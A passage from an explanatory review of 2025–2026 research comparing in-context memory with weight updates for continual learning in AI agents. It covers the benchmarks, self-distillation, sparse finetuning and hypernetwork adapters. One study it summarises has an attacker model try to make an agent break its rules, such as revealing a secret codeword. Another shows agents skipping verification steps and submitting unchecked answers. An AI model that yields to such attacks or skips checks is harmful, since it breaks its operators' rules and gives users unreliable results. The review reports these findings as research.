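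The second model did better than retrieval on four of the five tests when GPT-4o-mini wrote its training examples. Some of its leads were small, such as 3.4 percentage points on HumanEval, which is five or six of the 164 problems. Retrieval did better on MATH, and Yao and colleagues suggest that worked solutions to similar problems are especially useful in mathematics. Retrieval also did better on HotpotQA, by 83.33% to 79.67%, when the agent was a much larger model with 80 billion weights.

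The second model had learned from GPT-4o-mini's comments on thousands of problems, while DoT-bank could search only the problems a weaker model had solved by itself. When Llama also wrote the training examples, the second model lost its lead on HumanEval but kept one on HotpotQA. A fairer comparison would have put GPT-4o-mini's lists into a searchable store.

ParamMem is also an unusual example of an agent that learns in its weights, because the agent's own weights never change. The second model serves as a memory, but it generates a note for the task at hand instead of retrieving a stored one, and the agent reads that note as it would any other. The second model was trained entirely before the test, on problems prepared for that purpose, and not on the agent's experience in deployment.

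Xu and colleagues write that the advantage of storing lessons in weights grew on question types held out of training, as their theorem would predict. Yao and colleagues report no such comparison, but they do report that the two forms of memory work well together. When Llama wrote its own training examples, adding retrieval to the second model raised the score to 86.59% on HumanEval and 83.33% on HotpotQA, though the combined system also got another round of attempts at the problems it had failed.

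### The same facts in context and in weights

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, the same text either through fine-tuning or in its context. They then tested it on statements that followed from the text but did not appear there. The facts were invented, so the model could not have learned them in pretraining.

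One existing set of facts describes fictional celebrities. The training text might introduce Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time", and the test gives that description and asks for the name. With the text in its context, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning on the text instead, it scored close to zero, which is worse than guessing among the four possible names. The training text had described some other celebrities with the description before the name, and the fine-tuned model always preferred one of those names, whatever the question. An adapter for the retailer might fail in the same way. If its training text says only that the price column is in cents, it may not help the model answer which column is in cents.

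The researchers also tested logical deduction with made-up words. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to pick "All troff are yomp" out of six statements. Fine-tuning on the premises brought it above chance, but it did much better with them in its context. A larger test spread facts about 110 invented categories over 2,200 short articles. The advantage of context was smaller in this test, and the fine-tuned model got some reversed facts right, perhaps because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer. When the only fact the articles gave about a category was its parent category, the model made few correct inferences with either method.

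Putting documents in context also had weaknesses. With the largest sets, Lampinen and colleagues gave the model only an eighth of the documents, because more text interfered with its answers. The model also did much worse on questions about the celebrities when they replaced the names with nonsense words. With a smaller version of the model, fine-tuning worked better than context on some tests, including deduction. All of these models are old and belong to one family, so the gap may be a different size in current models.

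Fine-tuning improved greatly when the researchers put the text into the model's context, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and logical consequences, and added these to the training data. After this training, the model often did as well as it had with the text in context, and sometimes better. The poor results of plain fine-tuning therefore show that training on a statement may not teach a model what follows from it, even though the model in these experiments could work that out while the statement was in its context. They do not show that weights are a bad place to store knowledge.

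### Why the results point in different directions

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model can draw conclusions from facts it has been given, while Yao and colleagues tested whether an agent can solve a problem within five attempts. A varied set of hints can help an agent do that even if most of them are wrong. Yao and colleagues trained the second model for variety, and that alone may have raised scores, without the model learning any general rule.

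The experiments also differ in how much they depend on search. In the experiments with Gemini, the context held the whole text or a large sample of it, so there was little risk of retrieving the wrong passages. A memory that returns five records out of thousands could do far worse. DoT-bank's results reflect one search method over one small store, so they can't show how the agent would have done with all of the second model's training examples in its context.

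Other comparisons are mixed too. According to Xu and colleagues, Mosbach and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning and in-context learning generalised about equally well to new kinds of data when both methods used the same models and examples. Yang and colleagues (2026) found that retrieval helped a lot with questions that combined several recent facts, but that fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy overall.

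A smaller experiment by Lampinen and colleagues comes closest to the theorem. They invented an operation on formulas, loosely modelled on differentiation, with one rule for each type of function and another for products. For example, 35ˣ · sin(x) becomes sin(x) · 35ˣ + x³⁵ · meep(x). The model saw products of some types of function and then had to transform products of types it had never seen together. With few examples, it generally did better with them in its context than after fine-tuning. Adding more examples hardly changed its results from context but kept improving its results after fine-tuning.

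These results partly support both sides. A fixed model could apply an unfamiliar rule to unseen combinations, using fewer examples than training required. But adding more examples to the context brought little benefit, as Xu and colleagues assume when they hold ᾱ constant. The results do not give a value for ᾱ, because the researchers scored how closely the output's text matched the correct formula, and a formula with one wrong sign would still score highly. Both methods handled unseen combinations about as well as new examples of familiar ones, so neither seemed to have particular difficulty with unseen combinations.

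Xu and colleagues propose a longer test in which an agent works in one field for many sessions, meets each concept only in isolation, and then answers questions about combinations. They predict that accuracy will rise with experience for an agent that really learns and stay flat for one that only retrieves. In their theorem, however, both systems see examples of combinations. An agent that had met each discount code separately would have no evidence of how the retailer combines them, whether it kept its experience in notes or in weights. The test would be fairer if the agent saw some of the pairs and answered questions about the rest.

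## Experiments that compare memory with weight updates

Lampinen and colleagues gave their models prepared facts, but a deployed agent has to learn from whatever tasks it is given. In 2026 several groups gave agents series of related tasks and measured how much the earlier tasks helped with the later ones. Their results conflict. In one study, weight updates nearly tripled an agent's success rate, while putting past experience in its context slightly lowered it. In another, putting past experience in the context helped two and a half times as much as weight updates.

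### What frontier models gain from memory

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six series of tasks whose regularities an agent can discover only by doing the tasks. One series closely resembles the retailer's case. The agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon products and reviews, in which prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for the other two product groups. It may run up to 15 SQL queries before each answer. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0, so an agent that remembers how the database works scores higher.

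The other series are 19 bug fixes in two Python projects, 90 radio scans that together show which channels are in use, 20 reports on a fictional disease, 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits, and 12 annual sales forecasts for a furniture shop.

To measure an agent's gain, Asawa and colleagues also have it do every task with no memory of the others. The series use different scoring, so they divide the gain by the most that the agent could have added to its score without memory:

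normalised gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

Here r_with and r_without are the average rewards with and without memory, and r_max is the highest possible average. If an agent answers every database question correctly, averaging six queries without memory and three with it, its average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The maximum is 1, so its normalised gain is 0.2/0.4, or 50%.

The table gives averages over the six series for three of the models. Full context replays the whole raw history for as long as it fits. Claude Code keeps one long conversation but condenses it as it grows. The notepad holds notes that the model itself rewrites, while Mem0 extracts notes automatically and retrieves the ten best matches.

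| Model | Form of memory | Normalised gain | Average cost of a series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE playbook | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |
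| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% | $13.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full context | 6.2% | $15.20 |

Elaborate memory systems have shown no clear advantage over keeping the history in the context when it fits in the window. Asawa and colleagues go further and conclude that keeping the history in the context works better than dedicated memory systems. That is true of Sonnet, and of GPT-5.4 compared with ACE and the notepad. But with GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched full context on gain at almost the same cost, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with the notepad. The margins of error are also wide, about 9 points either way for GPT-5.4 with full context.

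No agent could reach 100%, so the gain of 25.4% is better than it sounds. The maximum for the database series assumes that the agent answers every question correctly without a single query, even the first question about a database it has never seen. Still, the agents could have learned more, since none of them worked out the hidden pattern in the disease reports, although experts had judged it learnable.

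With full context, Sonnet learned most from the sales forecasts and radio scans, and very little from poker or bug fixes. The result for bug fixes fits Amodei's claim that a model can get what it needs by reading the code, though Sonnet may have failed to use what it had seen. Claude Code gained 65.1% on the sales forecasts. In that series, files persist from one year to the next, and a sample session in the paper shows an agent fitting a statistical model to several years of sales. Some of the gain may therefore come from small models the agent fitted, which Byrnes would count as learning done by the training code.

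The benchmark accepts any method of learning, but Asawa and colleagues tested none that changes the language model's weights. A newer benchmark, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), separately defines learning in a network's weights and learning in an agent's harness.

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) also kept the weights fixed, but they let the agent attempt each task four times. In each of the 97 tasks, a simulated customer asked a bank's agent for help, and the agent had to find the relevant policies among about 700 documents. With ordinary document retrieval and no memory of earlier conversations, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of its attempts. In the other versions, it could write a rule after each conversation, in the form "when this happens, do that", and search its saved rules later. Its success rate was 10.3% when it learned only whether it had succeeded,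 and 17.0% when it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. With such corrections, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

Tablan and colleagues argue that the agent did more than store answers, because the simulated customer behaves differently each time and the agent has to recognise when a rule applies. They also gave each model the rules that the other had written, and both did better than without memory. Mistral reached 28.9% with Sonnet's rules, well above its result with its own. This shows that one model's notes can help another, but it doesn't rule out stored answers, which would also help another model.

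The first attempts are a better test of whether lessons help on new tasks. The agent tried every task once before retrying any, so by the later tasks it had lessons from most of the others. Yet with corrections, Mistral solved only 9 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 6 without memory, and Sonnet solved 26, compared with 22. By the fourth attempt, Sonnet solved 48. The agents therefore learned to handle cases they had seen before but gained little on new ones. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because each task depends on its own rule. They work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once.

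### Training and replay on the same attempts

Mirtaheri and colleagues compared memory with training directly, scoring an agent only on tasks it had not yet attempted. Their agent, Qwen3.5-9B, worked through 22 bug fixes for Xarray (a Python library), 21 tasks with files in simulated apps, 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory, and the 44 SQL repairs. Its score on each task was the average of 16 separate attempts, which were added to its context or used to train it only after scoring. One or two further rounds at the same task added experience but did not count toward the score. The researchers repeated each series in five random orders.

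The context held whole past attempts, up to about 76,000 tokens. The best policy kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding attempts once the space was full. To update the weights, the researchers used either GRPO or a self-distillation method called SDPO. In self-distillation, a second copy of the model reads the same task with extra help, such as a successful attempt or feedback on a failed one. The copy assigns probabilities to the tokens of the agent's attempt, and training moves the agent's probabilities towards the copy's. If this works, the agent later acts as the copy would, but without needing the extra help.

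| Method | Xarray | Apps | Laboratory | SQL | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory, no training | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Self-distillation alone | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| GRPO alone | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Best context policy | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Best context policy with GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

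Context added 20.6 percentage points to the average and GRPO added 8.2. Adding GRPO to the best context policy raised the average by another 2.2 points, not much more than the uncertainty in the two averages, and the agent did worse on the app tasks. GRPO helped more when the context was worse. One policy kept the best attempt from each round even if it had failed, and GRPO raised its average from 43.5% to 49.8%, with an improvement in all 20 series. The best context policy reached about the same average without any training, so at this scale, choosing past attempts well helped roughly as much as training on them.

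A few past attempts were often enough to improve performance. On Xarray, under the policy that kept failures, the agent typically ran out of space after about four tasks and did the rest of the series with attempts from only about three earlier tasks in its context. It still averaged 35.6%, compared with 13.4% for an agent with no memory. This resembles GPT-3's improvement after a few worked examples, but it provides little evidence of how an agent would use hundreds of them.

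SQL repair was the only environment where GRPO alone did slightly better than the best context policy. It also had twice as many tasks as the others, so the agent trained for longer. This could mean that weight updates catch up as experience accumulates, but the difference is less than half a point. Mirtaheri and colleagues later tested two larger sets, with 32 and 64 tasks, running each in only one task order. Adding GRPO to context raised success by 6.4 and 4.3 points.

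The adapter did add something useful to the saved attempts. After one series of Xarray tasks, Mirtaheri and colleagues retested an agent that had learned by GRPO and saved its past attempts. It succeeded in 43.8% of attempts with both the adapter and the saved attempts, 32.1% with the adapter alone and 23.6% with the saved attempts alone. Because the retest used the same tasks, the agent may have partly memorised them. On the app tasks, the adapter alone did worse than the original model.

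In *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), weight updates helped an agent resist attacks far better than memory did. The agent, the small model Qwen3-8B, has to follow several rules at once, such as always answering in formal English and never revealing a codeword. Another model gets up to three tries per scenario to make it break a rule, and sees how its earlier tries went. Over 100 scenarios with different rules, the agent resisted 27.2% of the time without any learning and 24.1% with records of earlier attacks in its context. Updating the weights raised the rate to 43.9% and 49.0% with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, and to 75.2% with self-distillation.

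Those results include scenarios from training, but the agent also improved on new ones. On scenarios it had not reached yet, it resisted an average of 61.2% of the time with self-distillation and 28.3% with records in its context.

The context version, however, had much less information. Its records contained the attacker's message, the result and short standard feedback, but not the agent's reply, so it had no examples of good answers, while self-distillation used the agent's own successful replies. Fallah and colleagues also limited the context version to 20,000 tokens. Answers that exceeded the length limit counted as failures, so some of the improvement may come from training the model to finish within the limit.

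Even a fuller record might not have helped much, because the agent already has the rules in its context and breaks them anyway, and a list of old attacks contains no information about the next scenario's rules. The agent needs to put its instructions ahead of the user's message more reliably. By contrast, if an agent doesn't know how to move a file in an unfamiliar app, one successful transcript can solve the problem. This difference may explain much of the disagreement between Fallah and colleagues and Mirtaheri and colleagues.

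### Checks that agents stopped making

Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents also worked differently when they were given transcripts of past attempts. On the app tasks, they soon nearly stopped consulting the documentation, because the transcripts already showed how to use the apps. They also searched less code on Xarray and surveyed fewer rooms in the laboratory. The retailer wants its note about cents to save work in the same way.

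But the agents also skipped checks that each new task needed. On SQL repairs, they increasingly submitted an answer without running any queries. One app task was to split a $119 electricity bill equally with three roommates. In one attempt, an agent with past experience in its context asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted immediately. An agent that had also trained with GRPO divided 119 by 4 to get $29.75, made the three requests and read them back before submitting. Agents succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts at this task with context alone, and in all 16 with both context and GRPO training.

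The pattern was similar in the other environments. Adding GRPO kept the number of lookups low but led to more checks, such as running a test before and after changing the code. The researchers hypothesize that this happens because GRPO rewards results on the current task, so if an old transcript leads the model to take a shortcut that fails, training makes that shortcut less probable. They think self-distillation lacks this safeguard because the copy of the model that acts as the teacher may take the same shortcuts from its own context.

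Agents that check more don't always succeed more. In one SQL task, an agent with context and GRPO ran a query in all 16 attempts and succeeded in 2, while an agent with context and self-distillation never ran one and succeeded in 6. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the restored checks caused the higher scores. They also didn't test simpler remedies, such as an instruction in the context to run a query before every submission, which might have restored that check without training.

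### New domains, changed facts and slow drift

An agent that no longer checks what it learned earlier is especially vulnerable when its environment changes. In Asawa and colleagues' series of database questions, the database changes after question 20. For example, a column with new electronics prices appears beside the old one, and an agent that relies on what it learned earlier will keep reporting the old prices. The researchers found that agents often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

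Asawa and colleagues measured how well experience carries over when conditions change by looking separately at the first task after each change, when the agent has only old experience to use. Both ACE and GPT-5.4 with full context gained almost nothing on those tasks. Nearly all of their gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions. Sonnet with the notepad kept the most across changes, although it gained less overall than Sonnet with full context. Condensed notes may therefore have some advantage when conditions change.

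*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests eight methods on changes of this sort. GEPA and ACE change only text. GEPA rewrites the instructions and keeps the versions that score best, and ACE maintains its playbook. Four methods change all the weights: ordinary fine-tuning, a form of self-distillation called SDFT, GRPO, and a method the paper calls SDPO. The other two are in-place test-time training, which resets after every input, and Cartridges, which trains a compact block of stored results for the model to read before each question.

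The first experiment trained the model on using software tools, then on financial calculations and finally on biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised the score on financial calculations by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared during the biology stage. The same happened with ACE, to a lesser degree. SDFT, which keeps the model close to its previous version, was the only method that left the model at or above its starting score in all three subjects. Cartridges and test-time training had little effect or made the model worse.

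GEPA's loss is weaker evidence against using text instead of weight updates than it appears, because the experiment let GEPA carry only one set of instructions from stage to stage. A company could keep separate instructions for finance and biology and use memory search to choose between them. Each subject also had its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. Instructions tuned for biology may therefore have caused the model to format its financial answers incorrectly without affecting its ability to do the calculations. None of the eight methods searches a store of past records, so the experiment provides little evidence about retrieval.

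For changed facts, the team compared copies of Wikipedia from four dates between November 2025 and February 2026. At each stage, the team gave the model 500 changed facts and tested it on both changed and stable facts. GEPA did best on the changed facts but worse and worse on the stable ones. With SDFT, the score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. GRPO improved on the changed facts without this decline on the stable ones.

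However, many of the "changed facts" were only reformatted entries or reordered lists. The team repeated the test with changes that a language model had judged to be real, and gave partial credit for nearly right answers. Most of the damage to stable facts then disappeared. Ordinary fine-tuning and SDFT did no harm, but they didn't teach the model the new facts either. On the last set of changed facts, SDPO scored 0.22 and GRPO about the same, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. The cleaner test suggests that small training runs mostly fail to change a model's beliefs rather than corrupting them.

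GRPO did badly at predicting share prices from company filings. Many of the outcomes depend on luck, so GRPO often rewarded poor predictions that happened to come true. GEPA and ACE also got worse on future years. SDFT's accuracy rose to about 62% on future years but stayed near 50% on past ones. The filings end in 2020, so the 62% figure can cover only one year's 50 test filings, and guessing would score at least that high about 6% of the time. Cartridges was steadier, at 55% to 58% for both past and future years.

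The chains of actions in a mail program are the paper's only tests of an agent using tools over many steps. The team gave Qwen-32B a playbook and fine-tuned Qwen-8B on a stronger agent's successful attempts. Fine-tuning raised Qwen-8B's success rate on three-step chains from zero to 40.0%, and the model completed 20.0% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. With the playbook, Qwen-32B completed 46.5% of three-step chains. These results don't establish whether the playbook or fine-tuning works better, because the models differ in size and Qwen-8B learned from a stronger agent's work.

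### Why the results differ

The five studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | Models | Source of experience | Methods that change weights | Amount of experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asawa and colleagues | Claude, GPT and Gemini | The agent's own work, once per task | None | 12 to 120 tasks per series |
| Tablan and colleagues | Mistral Large, Claude Sonnet 5 | The agent's own work, with verdicts or corrections | None | 97 tasks, four attempts each |
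| Mirtaheri and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | The agent's own work, 32 or 48 attempts per task | GRPO, self-distillation | 21 to 44 tasks per series |
| *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* | Mostly Qwen3-8B | About 500 prepared examples per stage | Fine-tuning, SDFT, GRPO, SDPO | 3 to 6 stages, apart from the mail tasks |
| Fallah and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | The agent's own replies, up to three per scenario | PPO, REINFORCE++, self-distillation | 100 scenarios |

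One important difference between these experiments is how much of the agent's experience reaches the context. Mirtaheri and colleagues replayed whole attempts in the context, and this did better than training on average. Fallah and colleagues supplied only brief records without the agent's replies. In the Berkeley-led comparison, GEPA and ACE condensed hundreds of examples into instructions or a playbook. In both of these cases, the text left out much of what the training runs used, so weight updates did best against the text memories that contained the least. A fair test would let the memory system search the same records that the training program uses.

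The source of the experience also matters. Prepared examples suit fine-tuning because they come with correct answers. An agent that learns from its own attempts needs some successes to imitate, and a small model may fail at a task every time. For such an agent, a whole successful attempt is especially valuable in the context because it can show the agent how to complete a similar task.

GRPO also needs several attempts at the same task, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible in real work. A bank's agent can't answer the same customer 16 times to learn which answer she prefers. Fallah and colleagues left GRPO out for this reason and trained only on experience that a deployed agent would have. They compensated by reusing each piece of experience in many updates. With self-distillation, the final success rate was 45.3% when the system discarded each reply after about one update and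 75.2% when it kept replies for up to 50 updates. Mirtaheri and colleagues took only three training steps per task with self-distillation, which may be one reason it did so poorly in their experiments.

The studies use the name SDPO for different methods. Mirtaheri et al. and Fallah et al. both use a copy of the model with extra information as the teacher, though with different formulas. The Berkeley-led team trains on pairs of better and worse answers, so its SDPO result neither confirms nor contradicts the other two.

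A larger model could favor either memory or weight updates. Small models tend to use long contexts poorly, so a larger model might gain more from the same past attempts. The card game results for Claude Fable 5 suggest this, although they are the company's own. But a larger model also succeeds more often, which gives a training program more good attempts to learn from. Asawa and colleagues found that gains with full context varied widely even among frontier models, from 6.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.4% for Sonnet. These gains don't simply follow general ability, since the more expensive Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, less than Sonnet.

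### Months of work by a frontier model

All the direct comparisons of memory with weight updates use models with about 8 or 9 billion weights. The studies that include frontier models test them only with memory, so none of the studies in this section compares the two methods on the kind of system that companies would use in place of an employee.

The agents in these experiments also get little experience. At ten tasks a day, the retailer's agent would do about 1,250 tasks in six months of working days, more than ten times as many as in the longest series Asawa and colleagues used. They kept their series short because longer ones cost more and are harder for experts to check. The furniture shop's forecasts cover 12 years, but the agent makes only one forecast per year and has no daily work between forecasts.

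Raw replay, the strongest form of memory in these experiments, would probably outgrow the context window within six months. On Xarray, past attempts from six or seven tasks took up about 76,000 tokens, or roughly 12,000 per task. At that rate, 1,250 tasks would fill about 15 million tokens, about seven times the largest context windows in common use. The agent would have to condense its history or search it, and the experiments with frontier models don't establish how well it would do either. A series of 44 tasks also can't show whether weight updates would still be improving an adapter after a thousand.

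Feedback would also be worse in real deployments. All five studies used a program or a known answer to judge whether the agent had succeeded, but Tablan and colleagues point out that deployed agents get feedback that is late, missing or wrong. Patel's video editors learn partly from an employer's taste and an audience's reactions. The retailer's finance manager may stop reading the agent's reports, which would leave very little to base a note or a training run on.

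## What it takes to update weights during deployment

Suppose the retailer decides to train its agent every night on that day's work. It needs a training method that teaches the agent about the orders table without making the agent worse at other tasks, and it then has to run an agent whose weights change every night. Since late 2025, researchers have made real progress on such methods, though mostly with small models.

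### Why new training damages old abilities

A network with three weights is enough to show how catastrophic forgetting happens. The network decides whether to divide an amount by 100, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Every question about money uses the weight m. Questions about the orders table also use o, and questions about the wages table use w:

orders = m + o
wages = m + w

All three weights start at zero, so both outputs are 0. That is correct for wages, which the company stores in dollars, but wrong for orders. Someone then trains the network on the orders question alone. Gradient descent raises m and o equally, because the error depends equally on both, and stops when each is 0.5. The output for orders is now 1, which is correct, but the output for wages has also risen to 0.5, even though no training example mentioned wages.

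In a language model, billions of shared weights can interfere in this way. Hou and colleagues cite experiments by Luo and colleagues in which continual fine-tuning damaged models' knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Among models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the larger ones lost more. Some of the loss may be only apparent, since Zheng and colleagues found that a model can keep the underlying knowledge but stop applying it to the task. They also found that freezing the lowest layers largely prevents this.

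The small network also illustrates the traditional remedies. One is replay, which includes the wages question in the training as well. Gradient descent then settles on m = 1/3, o = 2/3 and w = −1/3, and both answers are right. This kind of replay is different from raw replay, which puts old attempts in the context. Another remedy is to penalise changes to m, so that o changes more. A stricter version freezes m and w, so o rises to 1 and the answer about wages stays at 0.

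Replay can work well in real models. According to Hou and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues trained models with 405 million and 10 billion weights on large new collections of text. The models forgot almost nothing when the training mixed in a little of the old text and adjusted the size of the training steps. So forgetting isn't inevitable for a developer that still has the old data, but the retailer doesn't have it. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues also object, in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), that a model has to rehearse more and more material as its experience grows.

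### Training on the model's own answers

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, reduce forgetting without any old data. They introduced SDFT, the form of self-distillation that did best at preserving earlier subjects in the Berkeley-led comparison. The copy that acts as the teacher reads a demonstration c, such as an expert's answer, with each question x. The model itself reads only x and writes its own answer y. Training reduces the average of

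log [ π_θ(y | x) / π(y | x, c) ]

over those answers. The average is zero when the model gives the same probabilities without the demonstration as with it. (In practice, a version that measures the gap in the opposite direction worked best.)

Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the expert's exact words, including phrasing it would not have produced itself. A copy of the model that is shown the demonstration can give the right answer in its own style, so learning from that answer requires less change to the weights. On a test of choosing software tools, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the problems without a demonstration and all of them with one. The copy with the demonstration was 0.68 away from the original model on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, compared with 1.26 for the model after ordinary fine-tuning.

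Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence. With self-distillation, the model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, but with ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill fell once training moved to the next.

The researchers also taught the model new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. The answers to indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, did not appear explicitly in the training questions.

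| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on the articles alone | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Retrieval that always finds the right article | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation did almost as well as a search that always returns the right article, which a real search would sometimes fail to do. In the Berkeley-led experiments, however, the same method taught a model almost none of the changed facts. The amount of training data may explain the difference, since Shenfeld and colleagues had turned 200,000 tokens of articles into about a million tokens of questions and answers.

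Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. Its results also depend on how well the model learns from its context. On the chemistry questions, it scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning with a model of 3 billion weights, but four points higher with 7 billion and seven points higher with 14 billion. This trend is promising for frontier models, but the reliance on in-context learning also limits what the method can teach. The teacher is a copy of the model with a demonstration in its context, so training mainly makes permanent what the model can already do when shown a demonstration. Shenfeld and colleagues had difficulty, for example, turning a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning. Some forgetting remained, and trained models sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text" when there was no text.

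*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar advantage when a model learns from its own attempts at programming problems. Self-distillation balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO did.

### Changing only a few weights

Lin and colleagues limit forgetting by changing only the weights specific to the new material. Their model has 1.3 billion weights, and a table of a million memory slots replaces part of one layer. For each token, the model looks up at most 128 slots and combines their contents.

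Some slots help with almost any text, as m did in the small network, while others matter only for a few topics, as o did. To tell them apart, Lin and colleagues ran 1,000 batches of ordinary text through the model and counted how many of them used each slot. When a new fact arrives, slot i gets the score

(slot i's share of the new lookups) × log [ 1,001 / (bᵢ + 1) ]

where bᵢ is the number of ordinary batches that used it. A slot that all 1,000 batches used scores log 1, which is zero. For a slot that only nine of them used, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training changes only the slots with the highest scores, 500 of them in the main experiment.

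The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, then tested it on other general-knowledge questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA, and only 11% with the sparse method, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, but the model applies the adapter to every question, so the adapter can worsen answers to unrelated questions while it is attached.

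The model was small, and its developers had built the memory table into it before pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) instead adds such tables to already pretrained models, and also reports very little forgetting. Lin and colleagues accept that retrieval is the natural solution for facts today. They are more interested in skills such as programming, where it is harder to know what to retrieve, but they have not yet tested their method on such skills.

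### Adapters made in one step

Doc-to-LoRA makes an adapter from a document in less than a second by doing most of the training in advance. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, train a second network, called a hypernetwork, that reads a document c and outputs an adapter H(c). They train it on many documents so that

P(answer | question; weights θ + H(c)) ≈ P(answer | question and c; weights θ)

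The model with the adapter should answer as the original model would with the document in its context. The hypernetwork can then process a new document in a single pass.

On SQuAD, a reading test with short passages, a Gemma model with 2 billion weights reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its context. Training a separate adapter for each passage took more than 100 seconds and gave worse results. In a smaller trial, the researchers gave this slower method 100 practice questions per passage. It took over ten minutes and reached 65.0%, compared with 86.6% for the hypernetwork. (With many more practice questions, they expect the slow method to win.)

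The adapter also saves memory. In a test with a number hidden in 128,000 tokens of text, reading the text took more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory, while the adapter needed less than 50 megabytes. However, the adapter found the number almost every time only in texts of up to about 40,000 tokens.

With this method, the retailer could turn Monday's transcript into an adapter before the next question arrived. But when the lesson is one line about cents, it is better to have the model read the line, since the adapter keeps only about five sixths of the benefit of reading. The hypernetwork is trained to imitate a model that has read the document, which gives no reason to expect the adapter to produce understanding that reading would not.

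Until recently, researchers had demonstrated such hypernetworks only on models with up to 14 billion weights. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) made adapters for a DeepSeek model with 284 billion. On unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model's most probable next token was correct 84.9% of the time with the adapter and 63.4% without. Predicting a document's tokens well doesn't guarantee that the model can reason about the document. *vSFT* (2026) applies the idea to agents. A supervisor comments on the agent's work, and a hypernetwork turns each comment into a change of weights.

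### Weights that change as the model reads

Other methods train the model on a long text while it reads. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) built a model that can look back at only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a training step on predicting those tokens, so it makes 128 updates over a 128,000-token book. Only some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers change, and each of those layers has a fixed part that protects what the model learned in pretraining. During training, the researchers optimised the starting weights so that these later updates would help.

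With 3 billion weights, the model predicted the text of books slightly better than a full-attention model, which attends to every earlier token, and it was 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. But when the researchers hid a passkey in a text of that length, the model found it only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. A model like this might learn the retailer's writing style from a year of emails and still fail to recall an invoice number. It also starts each new text from the same weights, so it keeps nothing from earlier texts unless the software saves the changed weights.

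Google's Titans, from December 2024, puts a small memory network beside a main network that stays frozen. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that the memory network takes a training step when an input is surprising, meaning it causes a large error, and lets older material fade. After fine-tuning on a test that scatters facts through long texts, Titans was still more than 90% accurate on texts of a million tokens.

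Some of the same researchers followed it in November 2025 with Nested Learning, in which different parts of a network change at different speeds. Fast parts store new information immediately, while slow parts preserve what is already there. In one experiment, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very little written material. With ordinary in-context learning, a model lost its ability to translate Manchu after learning Kalamang, but a version with three speeds kept almost all of it.

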